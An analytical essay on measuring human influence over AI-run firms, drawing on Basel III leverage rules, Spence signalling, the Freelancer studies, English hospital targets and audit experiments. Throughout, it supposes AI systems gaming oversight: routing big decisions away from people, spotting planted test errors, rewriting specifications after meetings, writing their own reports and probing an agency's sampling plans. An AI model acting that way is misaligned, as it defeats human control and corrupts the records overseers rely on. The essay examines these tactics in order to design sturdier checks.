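
Basel III, which international regulators first agreed in 2010, keeps the risk-weighted ratio and adds a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. A bank can improve its risk-weighted ratio by understating risk, but this doesn't affect its leverage ratio. It can earn more income at the same leverage ratio by buying riskier assets, but this lowers its risk-weighted ratio, provided the weights reflect the risk.

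A bank with $100 of assets and a true average risk weight of 80 per cent should hold $6.40 of capital under an 8 per cent risk-weighted rule. If it reports an average weight of 20 per cent, it needs only $1.60, which saves it $4.80. Adding a 5 per cent leverage rule keeps the requirement from falling below $5, so the bank gains nothing more by reporting a weight below 62.5 per cent. It can then save at most $1.40 by understating its risk.

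Buckmann and colleagues tested combinations of three measures on 76 large banks: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's dependable funding with what its longer-term assets need. Their rule flagged a bank that fell below any one of the three thresholds. When the aim was to catch about 80 per cent of failures or fewer, the leverage ratio alone worked as well as all three together. Above that level, the combination gave fewer false alarms and allowed lower thresholds. To catch 85 per cent of failures, the leverage ratio's cut-off had to be 5 per cent when used alone but 4.15 per cent in the combination, and the risk-weighted ratio's had to be 9.04 per cent alone but 5.52 per cent in the combination.

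The researchers chose these thresholds knowing which banks had failed, although they also ran tests on banks they had not used to set the thresholds. More seriously, most of the banks were not trying to satisfy all three rules in 2006. The results show that the ratios contained different information before regulators targeted them together.

The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, also puts a floor under the results of banks' own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what standard weights would give. The simulation by Aikman and colleagues supports the general idea of a floor. When they stopped the estimated default probability from falling below half its historical average, the model no longer left banks short of capital, except on the riskiest loans, and it generally required less capital than fixed weights. The model adjusted for risk in ordinary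 times, and the simple floor applied after long quiet periods, when the model was least reliable.

Some risks affect neither ratio. In a letter to regulators, *U.S. Regulators should raise -- not lower -- big bank capital requirements*, Berner and other economists (2025) point out that a 30-year US government bond has the same risk weight as a short-term government bill. A bank that replaces its bills with 30-year bonds changes neither ratio, but it can lose heavily if interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 largely because of this kind of risk.

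### The dispute over the 2025 change

Under the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, US regulators originally required the country's eight most systemically important banking groups to have a leverage ratio of 5 per cent, the international minimum of 3 plus an extra 2. In November 2025 they replaced the fixed 2 per cent with half of a surcharge that depends on how much damage each group's failure could do, as the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) reports. A group with a surcharge of 2 per cent now needs a leverage ratio of 4 per cent instead of 5. For subsidiary banks, the extra amount can't exceed 1 per cent. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, but banks could adopt it from January.

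The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop that matters only when the risk-weighted rules have failed. They also wanted to stop discouraging low-risk business such as trading government bonds, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025). FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quotes Greg Baer of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcoming the change for similar reasons.

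The two sides emphasise different figures. The Federal Reserve (2025) said that capital requirements for the parent companies would fall by less than 2 per cent, and that restrictions on the parents would generally keep capital released by subsidiaries from reaching shareholders. In a dissent, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) stressed that requirements for the subsidiary banks would fall by $219 billion, and doubted that the change would make the government bond market more resilient.

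Berner and his co-authors had objected that the official estimate assumed banks would not react. If the leverage ratio rarely constrains banks, they can rearrange their assets to lower their risk-weighted requirements until it does, and by then they will have less capital. They also criticised the link to the surcharge, which is itself based on an assessment of risk, because a mistake in that assessment can now affect both rules.

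In the earlier example, the bank can save $1.40 by understating its risk when the leverage minimum is 5 per cent, and $2.40 when it is 4 per cent. US law stops banks from using their own models to reduce their overall requirement below the one based on standard weights. But they can still understate their risk by choosing assets that are riskier than their standard weights imply.

The evidence from 2014 supports both sides. Banks did respond to a strict leverage rule by taking more risk, as the regulators feared. They also started to adjust well before the deadline, so an estimate that ignores their reactions is hard to trust. Berner and his colleagues suggest leaving central bank reserves and short-term government debt out of total assets and raising the required ratio to compensate. The Bank of England made a similar adjustment in 2017. Their proposal would reduce the penalty on the safest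 assets without requiring banks to estimate anything, although each exemption gives banks a new boundary to exploit.

### When simplicity helps the measurer more

A simple rule helps the measurer when outsiders can check its inputs. Anyone with a bank's accounts can calculate its leverage ratio, but checking a risk-weighted ratio may require checking thousands of the bank's own estimates. If a rule doesn't use such estimates, an AI system working for the bank can't game it by adjusting them.

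A simple rule favours the optimizer when it counts very different things as equal and switching between them is easy. Suppose a regulator requires people to make at least 80 per cent of a firm's decisions. The firm makes 100 decisions a month, ten worth $1 million each and 90 worth $1,000 each. If people make the 90 small decisions, the firm passes with 90 per cent, while its AI systems control 99 per cent of the money. The firm can do this without falsifying any records, and finding the strategy doesn't take great intelligence.

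If the firm weighted each decision by its own estimate of importance, the problem with banks' models would return. The regulator could instead weight decisions by the money involved, which outsiders can check, and also keep the rule that people make a minimum share of decisions by number. The firm would then have to give people most of the large decisions too. It could still let AI systems choose the options people see, and neither rule would detect that. A more capable optimizer would find more such gaps, so the regulator would need another kind of evidence. For example, it could ask the people involved which options they had rejected and why.

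## What makes evidence hard to fake, and does AI make it cheap?

Evidence is hard to fake when it takes much more time, effort or money to produce for those who lack the quality it shows. Economists call such evidence a costly signal. AI has already made many written signals easy for everyone to produce, and a committee's account of which options it rejected and why may well be one of them. AI has much less effect on evidence that takes years to build up or comes from a test that nobody can predict.

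### Why the difference in cost matters

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a qualification can reveal ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. Suppose an employer can't observe ability and pays an extra 10 to anyone with the qualification. The qualification costs able people 6 in fees and effort, and everyone else 12. Able people would gain 4 by getting it and the others would lose 2, so only able people get it.

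If AI cuts the costs to 1 and 1.5, able people gain 9 and the others gain 8.5. Able people still have the lower cost, but both costs are far below the reward, so everyone now gets the qualification and the employer learns nothing from it.

The employer can respond by requiring more qualifications. Eight such qualifications would cost able people 8 and the others 12, so again only able people would get them, but they would pay 8 to distinguish themselves instead of 6. This works only while the cost differs between the two groups. If AI cuts the cost of each qualification to 1 for both, the employer can't tell them apart, however many it requires.

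AI could even make evidence of human influence cheaper to fake than to produce honestly. A firm where people make the decisions has to hold meetings and record what they said, while a firm run by AI systems can generate convincing minutes in seconds. If the paperwork costs the first firm 3 and the second 0.1, only the second gains by producing it for a reward of 2.

Biologists have long argued about whether a signal must be wasteful to be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a high-quality male can bear the burden. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that the idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) call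 the principle erroneous and try to explain how it became so widely accepted. The alternative is that signals are honest because of a trade-off that is harsher for some animals than for others. For the same train, a weak peacock gives up more of its chance of survival than a strong one does.

Spence's example supports the critics. If the qualification cost able people nothing and everyone else 12, it would distinguish the two groups perfectly and nobody would waste anything. If it cost everyone 8, everyone would pay and the employer would learn nothing. A regulator should therefore give no credit for an expensive compliance programme that would have cost just as much with nobody in charge.

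### When a signal also reveals skill at gaming

Spence's applicants differ only in ability. Real ones also differ in how well they can improve a signal without improving what it stands for. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that such a signal mixes the two qualities, and that higher stakes make it reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done if nothing depended on it. The simplest version of the model appears in their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019):

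x = η + mβγ

Applied to firms, the terms are as follows:

- x is the score that a firm reports.
- η (eta) is the score it would report if nothing depended on it. Assume that this equals its true level of human influence.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's gaming ability.
- β (beta) is how strongly the firm's reward depends on its score.
- m is how easy the data are to manipulate.

Better AI raises m, and tougher rules raise β. In the table below, human influence and gaming ability vary equally among firms. The middle column assumes that they are unrelated, and the last column assumes that firms with less human influence tend to be better at gaming, with a correlation of −0.5:

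| m × β | Correlation of score with influence, gaming ability unrelated | Correlation of score with influence, gaming ability higher where influence is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.28 |

In the last row, a high score indicates low human influence if those best at gaming the score tend to have the least. Frankel and Kartik (2020) mention this reversal in slides on their work. It seems a real danger here, because the AI systems that replace a firm's staff can also write its reports.

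Scores become less informative because some firms are better at gaming them than others. If every firm overstated its score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Scores may therefore be least reliable while some firms have much better AI than others.

The model also shows how much a measurer should trust the scores. Suppose gaming ability is unrelated to influence, m is 1, both qualities have a standard deviation of 1, and each firm wants the highest rating it can get. A measurer who takes every score at face value has an average squared error of 1, the same as if they ignored the scores and gave every firm the average rating. If the measurer keeps recalibrating as firms react, the weight on the scores settles at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. Committing in advance to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, because firms then have less reason to game. The measurer has to keep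 to that weight even though the resulting data always seem to justify a higher one.

Higher stakes don't always make a signal worse. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM, which many students took because the government used it to rate schools. Federal universities adopted it for admissions between 2009 and 2017, at different times in different states. Where they did, the gap in scores between private and public school students widened by about 10 per cent, apparently partly because private schools prepared their students for the exam. Yet the correlation between scores and staying in college or graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the outcome. The results for later wages were inconclusive.

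Preparing for the Brazilian exam seems to have required or built skills that also helped at university. A firm's skill at producing evidence of human influence would be equally welcome if it came from staff who understood the firm's decisions, but the Brazilian result is little reason for reassurance if that skill comes from an AI system.

### What language models did to job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to one written signal, the job proposal, when language models arrived. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, spanning ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

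A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the job. Proposals that workers had copied from their other applications got no credit for tailoring. The site's click records showed how long each worker took from opening the job post to applying.

Before ChatGPT, workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker took only about a minute and a half. That was enough to make tailoring informative, but it also meant that a language model had very little effort to replace:

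| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among those hired (percentage points) | 1.7 | 0 |

Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged a score of 11.9, and those that workers spent longer on tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted good work. The time workers spent on a proposal still predicted good work about as well as it had earlier, but employers couldn't see how long workers had spent.

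Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, so employers had little other information to judge it by. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which made it hard for them to compete on price. The simulation holds everything else constant, so it estimates the effect of losing the signal, not what actually happened on the site.

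In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million applications to the same site in the months around April 2023, when the site launched its AI tool. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent.

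Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed. This is evidence against a large fall in the ability of the people hired, although the study covers only a few months after the launch and they call the result preliminary. Employers may also have recovered some of the lost information from work histories. This put newcomers at a disadvantage because they had no history to show.

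### Money and physical limits

People who risk their own money have a reason to act on what they believe. That is why the interest rates German banks charged remained informative about loan risk when the banks' reported estimates did not. A regulator could create a similar stake by making each firm deposit $5 million, which it loses if its staff can't take over from its AI systems during a surprise test. A firm whose trained staff fail 1 per cent of the time would lose $50,000 on average, while a firm whose untrained staff fail 80 per cent of the time would lose $4 million.

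This satisfies Spence's condition, but the difference in cost comes entirely from the test. Spending money on people doesn't create that difference, because an idle overseer earns the same salary as an attentive one. The deposit also has to be large enough. A firm that saves $10 million by not training anyone would rather lose the $5 million deposit, and better AI is likely to increase such savings.

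Physical measurements can be hard to fake too, as the road tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars showed, and an agency could similarly use people's physical limits. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than six and a half hours to read a 400-page, 100,000-word report. If a committee approves the report ten minutes after receiving it, its members haven't read it, and no AI system can make them read that fast.

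Such a check can show that oversight is missing but not that it is present. A firm can leave the report open on a screen overnight. It can also have the committee carefully read a two-page summary by the AI system that wrote the report.

### Cryptographic records

A digital signature lets anyone check whose secret key was used to sign a record and whether the record has changed since. Signing takes a fraction of a second, but forging a signature without the key should take an impossibly long time, because the forger would have to solve a very hard mathematical problem. This difference in effort between the honest signer and the forger is an extreme case of Spence's condition.

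A signature on a committee's decision would stop a firm from quietly rewriting its records a year later. But it wouldn't show that the member who signed had read anything or hadn't let an AI system use their signing key.

How hard these signatures are to forge also depends on what forgers know. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind them are hard. Experts trust the signatures because many capable people have failed to solve those problems, but that is evidence only about the people and machines that have tried.

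On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the replacement of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

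The affected cryptography hadn't changed, but it had worked only because nobody had found its weaknesses, and more capable optimizers found them. Users learned of the problem because the finders chose to disclose it. Someone who wanted to forge records would have kept quiet, and the forgeries would have passed every check. Even with disclosure, the public had trouble judging the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

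The findings don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. But new designs can also fail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had earlier used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk.

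The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing replacements. Problems that survive the attacks will deserve more confidence, unless AI undermines all of them. Green adds in his post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), that a full break is easy to confirm, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtler speedup is harder to check, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof.

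A record of human influence needs to last for decades, so an agency that switches to a new signature scheme must also protect its old records. Once forgers can break the old scheme, they can produce a signed record and backdate it by years. The agency may not know when that will happen, but it has to re-sign its whole archive under the new scheme beforehand or keep copies with institutions the forgers can't reach.

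### Trials of oversight and override

A more direct approach is to test what people can do, starting with whether they catch planted errors, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. Suppose an agency slips 40 faulty loan approvals into the thousands that a bank's staff review, and the staff catch 36. Their catch rate is 90 per cent, but with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent. The agency must also count how many sound approvals the staff reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

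A reply to the proposal warns that planted errors mostly test for failures that somebody expected. They also miss institutional reasons for bad oversight. Staff may notice a fault and do nothing because they fear liability, or the firm may respond too slowly. The agency could catch some of these problems by recording how long it takes somebody to correct each planted error.

An AI system that recognises the planted errors could point them out to the staff, who would then pass without finding anything. The agency can make this harder by using real past mistakes, which look like ordinary cases because they once were. If the system can't tell which cases are tests, it has to point out the errors in all of them, so the staff at least see the errors that matter. A very capable system might still recognise an old case from details the agency forgot to update.

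An override trial comes closest to the definition of human influence, because it changes what people decide and checks whether the outcome changes too. Imagine that a firm's staff choose between two suppliers, A and B, in 100 cases where they would accept either. The agency tosses a coin each time, and the staff issue the result as their own decision. Six months later, the agency checks which supplier the firm used:

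| Staff's decision | Cases | Firm used supplier A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 50 | 90 |
| Supplier B | 50 | 60 |

The staff's decision changed the chance of using supplier A by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The difference would be 100 points if the staff had full control and zero if they had none. The signed minutes would show the staff making all 100 decisions. The trial also reveals workarounds that the minutes would not record, such as an AI system rewriting the specifications after the meeting so that only supplier A qualifies.

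The coin toss makes the result credible because nothing else about the cases can explain the difference. But an agency can toss a coin only when either choice is acceptable. An AI system could follow the staff's instructions in those cases and work around them on more important decisions.

The trial also doesn't test who controls the list of options. To test this, the agency could add a reasonable option that the AI system had left out, in a random half of cases. If staff often chose the added option, the system's shortlists had been limiting their decisions. A rival AI system could help the agency find such options.

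### Which costs can't a more capable optimizer lower?

A more capable optimizer can produce text, imitate people and perform calculations more cheaply. It can therefore generate minutes, explanations and survey answers at lower cost, and perhaps eventually forge some signatures. It can also reduce expected penalties without changing the law, by making violations harder to detect. A fine of $100 million with a 10 per cent chance of detection costs a firm $10 million on average. If AI cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the average cost falls to $1 million.

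An optimizer can't calculate the result of a fair coin toss that hasn't happened yet, because no available information determines it. Random checks such as Freivalds' test therefore work against an optimizer of any capability, provided that it commits to its answer before the random draw. By contrast, the public information that people use to check signatures usually determines the secret key, so a clever enough method might recover it.

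Greater capability also doesn't reduce the time or human attention that some evidence requires. An AI system can't produce a ten-year record of successful human overrides in less than ten years, provided that outsiders recorded each override when it happened. A patient optimizer could behave well for a decade to earn trust, but people would have been able to override it during that decade. Similarly, a committee that questions a system for an hour has given it an hour of attention, although a persuasive system can influence what the members conclude.

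An optimizer that can't tell tests from ordinary decisions can pass reliably only by giving people the control that the tests measure. It would then have to give up as much to fake compliance as to comply, so faking would gain it nothing. To tell them apart, the optimizer has to learn the agency's plans, for example by breaking into its computers or winning over the official who draws the sample. Those attacks get easier as the optimizer becomes more capable, so the agency should draw its sample as late as possible and tell as few people as it can.

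## Can inspectors and professional judgment catch what indicators miss?

Inspectors can catch much of what indicators miss if the firms they inspect don't choose or pay them and if somebody acts on what they find. In field experiments, auditors working under these conditions reported pollution far more honestly, and government audits reduced the money missing from public projects. But when experts weigh standard information, a simple formula usually matches or beats them. Inspection is therefore most useful for uncovering facts that no indicator records. This becomes harder when an AI system can fabricate convincing answers to any question.

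### A question nobody prepared for

A firm that reports the same indicator every year knows what the agency will ask and can spend the year preparing its answer. An inspector can wait until arrival to decide what to ask, then base the next question on the reply. This gives the measurer the advantage of moving second, which the optimizer has when the indicator is fixed. For example, if a committee's minutes list three rejected options, the inspector can take one member aside and ask what was wrong with the second option.

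English health care shows what can happen when officials rely on reported figures instead. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each public health organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers who did badly risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results with other evidence. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients met the target of spending less than four hours in the department. In a survey of patients, only 77 per cent said they had spent less than four hours there.

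To meet a target of seeing patients within four hours, some hospitals kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

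This system included the ambulance services that the economist John Kay used as an example of Goodhart's law. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The eight-minute target applied only to life-threatening emergencies, and the share of calls that services classed this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

Much of this data came from the organisations being rated, but nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood suggest that central government had a reason not to look for gaming, because evidence of it would have cast doubt on the government's own success. When auditors spot-checked 41 organisations in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

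The targets also seem to have shortened waits. In the patient survey, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69 to 77 per cent in two years. By March 2003, almost no patients in England were officially waiting more than a year for a hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, the figures were 10, 16 and 22 per cent. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in LSE's account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the approach worked. Bevan and Hood think nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. The survey suggests that emergency department waits did get shorter, but that the official figures understated them.

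Inspectors who visited in person provided some of the evidence of gaming, and visitors can also hear from staff. Bevan and Hood cite an observation that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have exposed the high death rate in children's heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, where staff were distressed by what was happening.

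Bevan and Hood also consider Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical analysis of past deaths would have singled him out in 1988, but he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known that officials were monitoring deaths and the number that would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below it. They therefore recommend combining face-to-face scrutiny with random visits.

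Tip-offs require an insider who knows what is happening and is willing to talk. A firm that replaces most of its staff with AI systems also removes most of the people who could warn an inspector.

### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to report what the factory wanted. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but the required measurements cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

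Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
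- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

If an auditor invented the readings for ten plants, the chance of avoiding every repeat visit was only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also reported that 73 per cent of plants were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, while the engineers found 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this to about 5 per cent.

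Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives and did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Incentives also affected German banks, which reported less risk when their estimates determined how much capital they needed, but the auditors' new incentives made their figures more accurate.

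Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones. In a policy brief, Greenstone (2013) explains that the regulator used its harshest penalties, closure and disconnection from water and electricity, almost only against the plants that exceeded the limits by the most. Weaker penalties had little effect. The threat of closure or disconnection was credible because the regulator had disconnected about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

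Duflo and her co-authors introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The auditors' reports could also be checked against a reliable standard, because engineers can measure smoke and waste water. If an agency sent a second inspector to assess who really makes a firm's decisions, it would learn whether the two inspectors agreed but not whether they were right.

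### Where should inspectors look?

The same researchers studied the regulator's own inspections in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled inspections at a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, because the regulator already concentrated on plants it suspected. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. A simulation based on the experiment suggests that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

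This is good evidence for professional judgment, although the regulator had poor information and better monitoring would have helped it further. A formula might also be good at choosing where to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reports that randomly assigned safety inspections in the United States reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 per cent over five years. It estimates that choosing workplaces with a machine-learning model could prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the inspected workplaces for the same cost.

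But any method of choosing whom to inspect relies on signs of trouble, and a capable optimizer can hide them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms fake human control, an agency can make 100 visits, and every visit to one of these firms exposes it. If targeted visits start out three times as effective as random ones, the results might be:

| How firms that fake human control look to the agency | Exposed by targeted visits | Exposed by random visits, on average |
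|---|---|---|
| More suspicious than the others | 30 | 10 |
| The same as the others | 10 | 10 |
| Less suspicious than all the others | 0 | 10 |

An agency can test whether its warning signs still work by choosing some of the firms it visits at random. If the random visits catch as many violators per visit as the targeted ones, the signs no longer help the agency choose which firms to visit.

### Digging up the road

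Auditors can examine the wrong things even when they visit the right place. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800 each. After the grants arrived but before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely visit and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

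To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction, then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

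On average, about 24 per cent of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by eight percentage points, but almost 20 per cent was still missing in the villages that expected one. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely proved theft. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives in the audited villages, possibly to replace some of the money they could no longer take.

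The engineers' samples were harder to game than the accounts, because an official who alters a receipt doesn't change how much rock is in the road. An agency that inspects human control needs a similarly direct test, such as a trial of whether people can override the system.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measure clearly reduced the share of money that went missing. Invitations did reduce the money missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not from materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them without involving the village government.

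A reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that encouraging villagers to take part had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in villages with one. They argue that people who expect the government to check may leave the checking to it. Two checks that each work alone may therefore achieve less than expected when an agency uses them together.

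### When a formula does better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with formulas that a clerk could apply, where both used the same information to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the formula almost always did as well or better. In a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 per cent of studies favoured the experts.

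Some later evidence is more favorable to experts. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 studies, found that clinicians were about as good as statistical models at predicting which patients would do badly, and sometimes better. But 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the review is weak evidence against Meehl's view.

Experts also tend to overrule good formulas for bad reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their departures from it were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An agency that could identify such people would have a strong case for giving them discretion, but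 it would first have to learn how their decisions turned out.

The gap in ability between people and AI also affects whether professional judgment helps. In an analysis of 106 experiments described by epocrates, a medical reference service, working with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92 per cent, while physicians using it scored 76 per cent. According to Medical Economics, human checking can do harm because experts distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and because they lose their own skills as they come to rely on AI.

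These results don't show that a formula would be better at catching an AI system that fakes human control. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Meehl's result applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Most such studies also involve people or diseases that aren't trying to fool the formula. Nobody has a set of firms with known levels of human influence to derive a formula from, and firms would start adapting to one as soon as an agency used it.

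Meehl himself held that an expert should overrule a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema tonight if the expert knows that person has just broken a leg. A new method of gaming is likewise an important fact that the formula doesn't include. Most of the bail judges, however, seem to have mistaken ordinary cases for exceptions of this kind.

Inspectors and formulas can also be used together. A formula's inputs can include an interviewer's ratings, so inspectors could collect facts that no record contains and a formula could combine them. An inspector who finds something the formula doesn't cover should be able to refer the case for a fuller investigation, but not change the score directly.

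### How far do inspectors agree?

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, tested its inspectors' consistency by having two of them independently decide whether the same primary school was still good. They agreed on 22 of 24 schools in results it published in 2017. This is reassuring, but inspectors will often agree by chance when most schools pass. If each inspector passed nine schools in ten at random, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time.

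Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, stopped giving state schools a single overall grade in 2024, after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's suicide. Since November 2025, inspectors have graded several areas separately on a five-point scale. This gives parents more detail and reduces how much depends on any one judgment, but it also gives inspectors more chances to disagree. If two inspectors agreed 92 per cent of the time on each of six areas, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all six for only 61 per cent of schools.

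Anyone designing a rating of human influence would face the same choice between a single grade and separate grades for staffing, access to information and power to override. A single grade attracts the most pressure and hides the most detail. With separate grades, a change in one may reflect only a change of inspector.

### Panels people learn to please

British universities, whose audits Strathern studied, combine metrics with professional judgment. In the Research Excellence Framework, panels of academics read and grade work that each university submits, and the results help determine its public funding. Some panels also consult citation counts, but a high count shouldn't be enough to earn a high grade, because the panels assess the research itself.

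But universities have some control over what the panels see. In the 2014 exercise, they could choose which researchers to include. A department with five people producing work graded 4 and five producing work graded 2 would have averaged 3 if it had submitted everyone. It could have raised that to 4 by leaving out the second group, without improving any research. The 2021 exercise required universities to include all staff with significant responsibility for research.

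Shehata's *When university metrics backfire* describes subtler responses, drawing on 52 interviews at 18 British business schools. Academics managed their publication lists strategically and adjusted their research topics to what they thought journals wanted. Managers also tried to improve their institutions' results. Interviews can show how people game an assessment but not how common it is, and the study doesn't test whether the panels gave undeserved grades.

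Still, these responses show that people can adapt to expert judgment, just as they can to a formula, once they learn what the experts tend to like. Researchers may adapt long before the panel meets by avoiding a risky question because they expect a poor grade. Similarly, if an inspector grades committees on how well they explain their decisions, firms could learn to choose decisions that are easy to explain.

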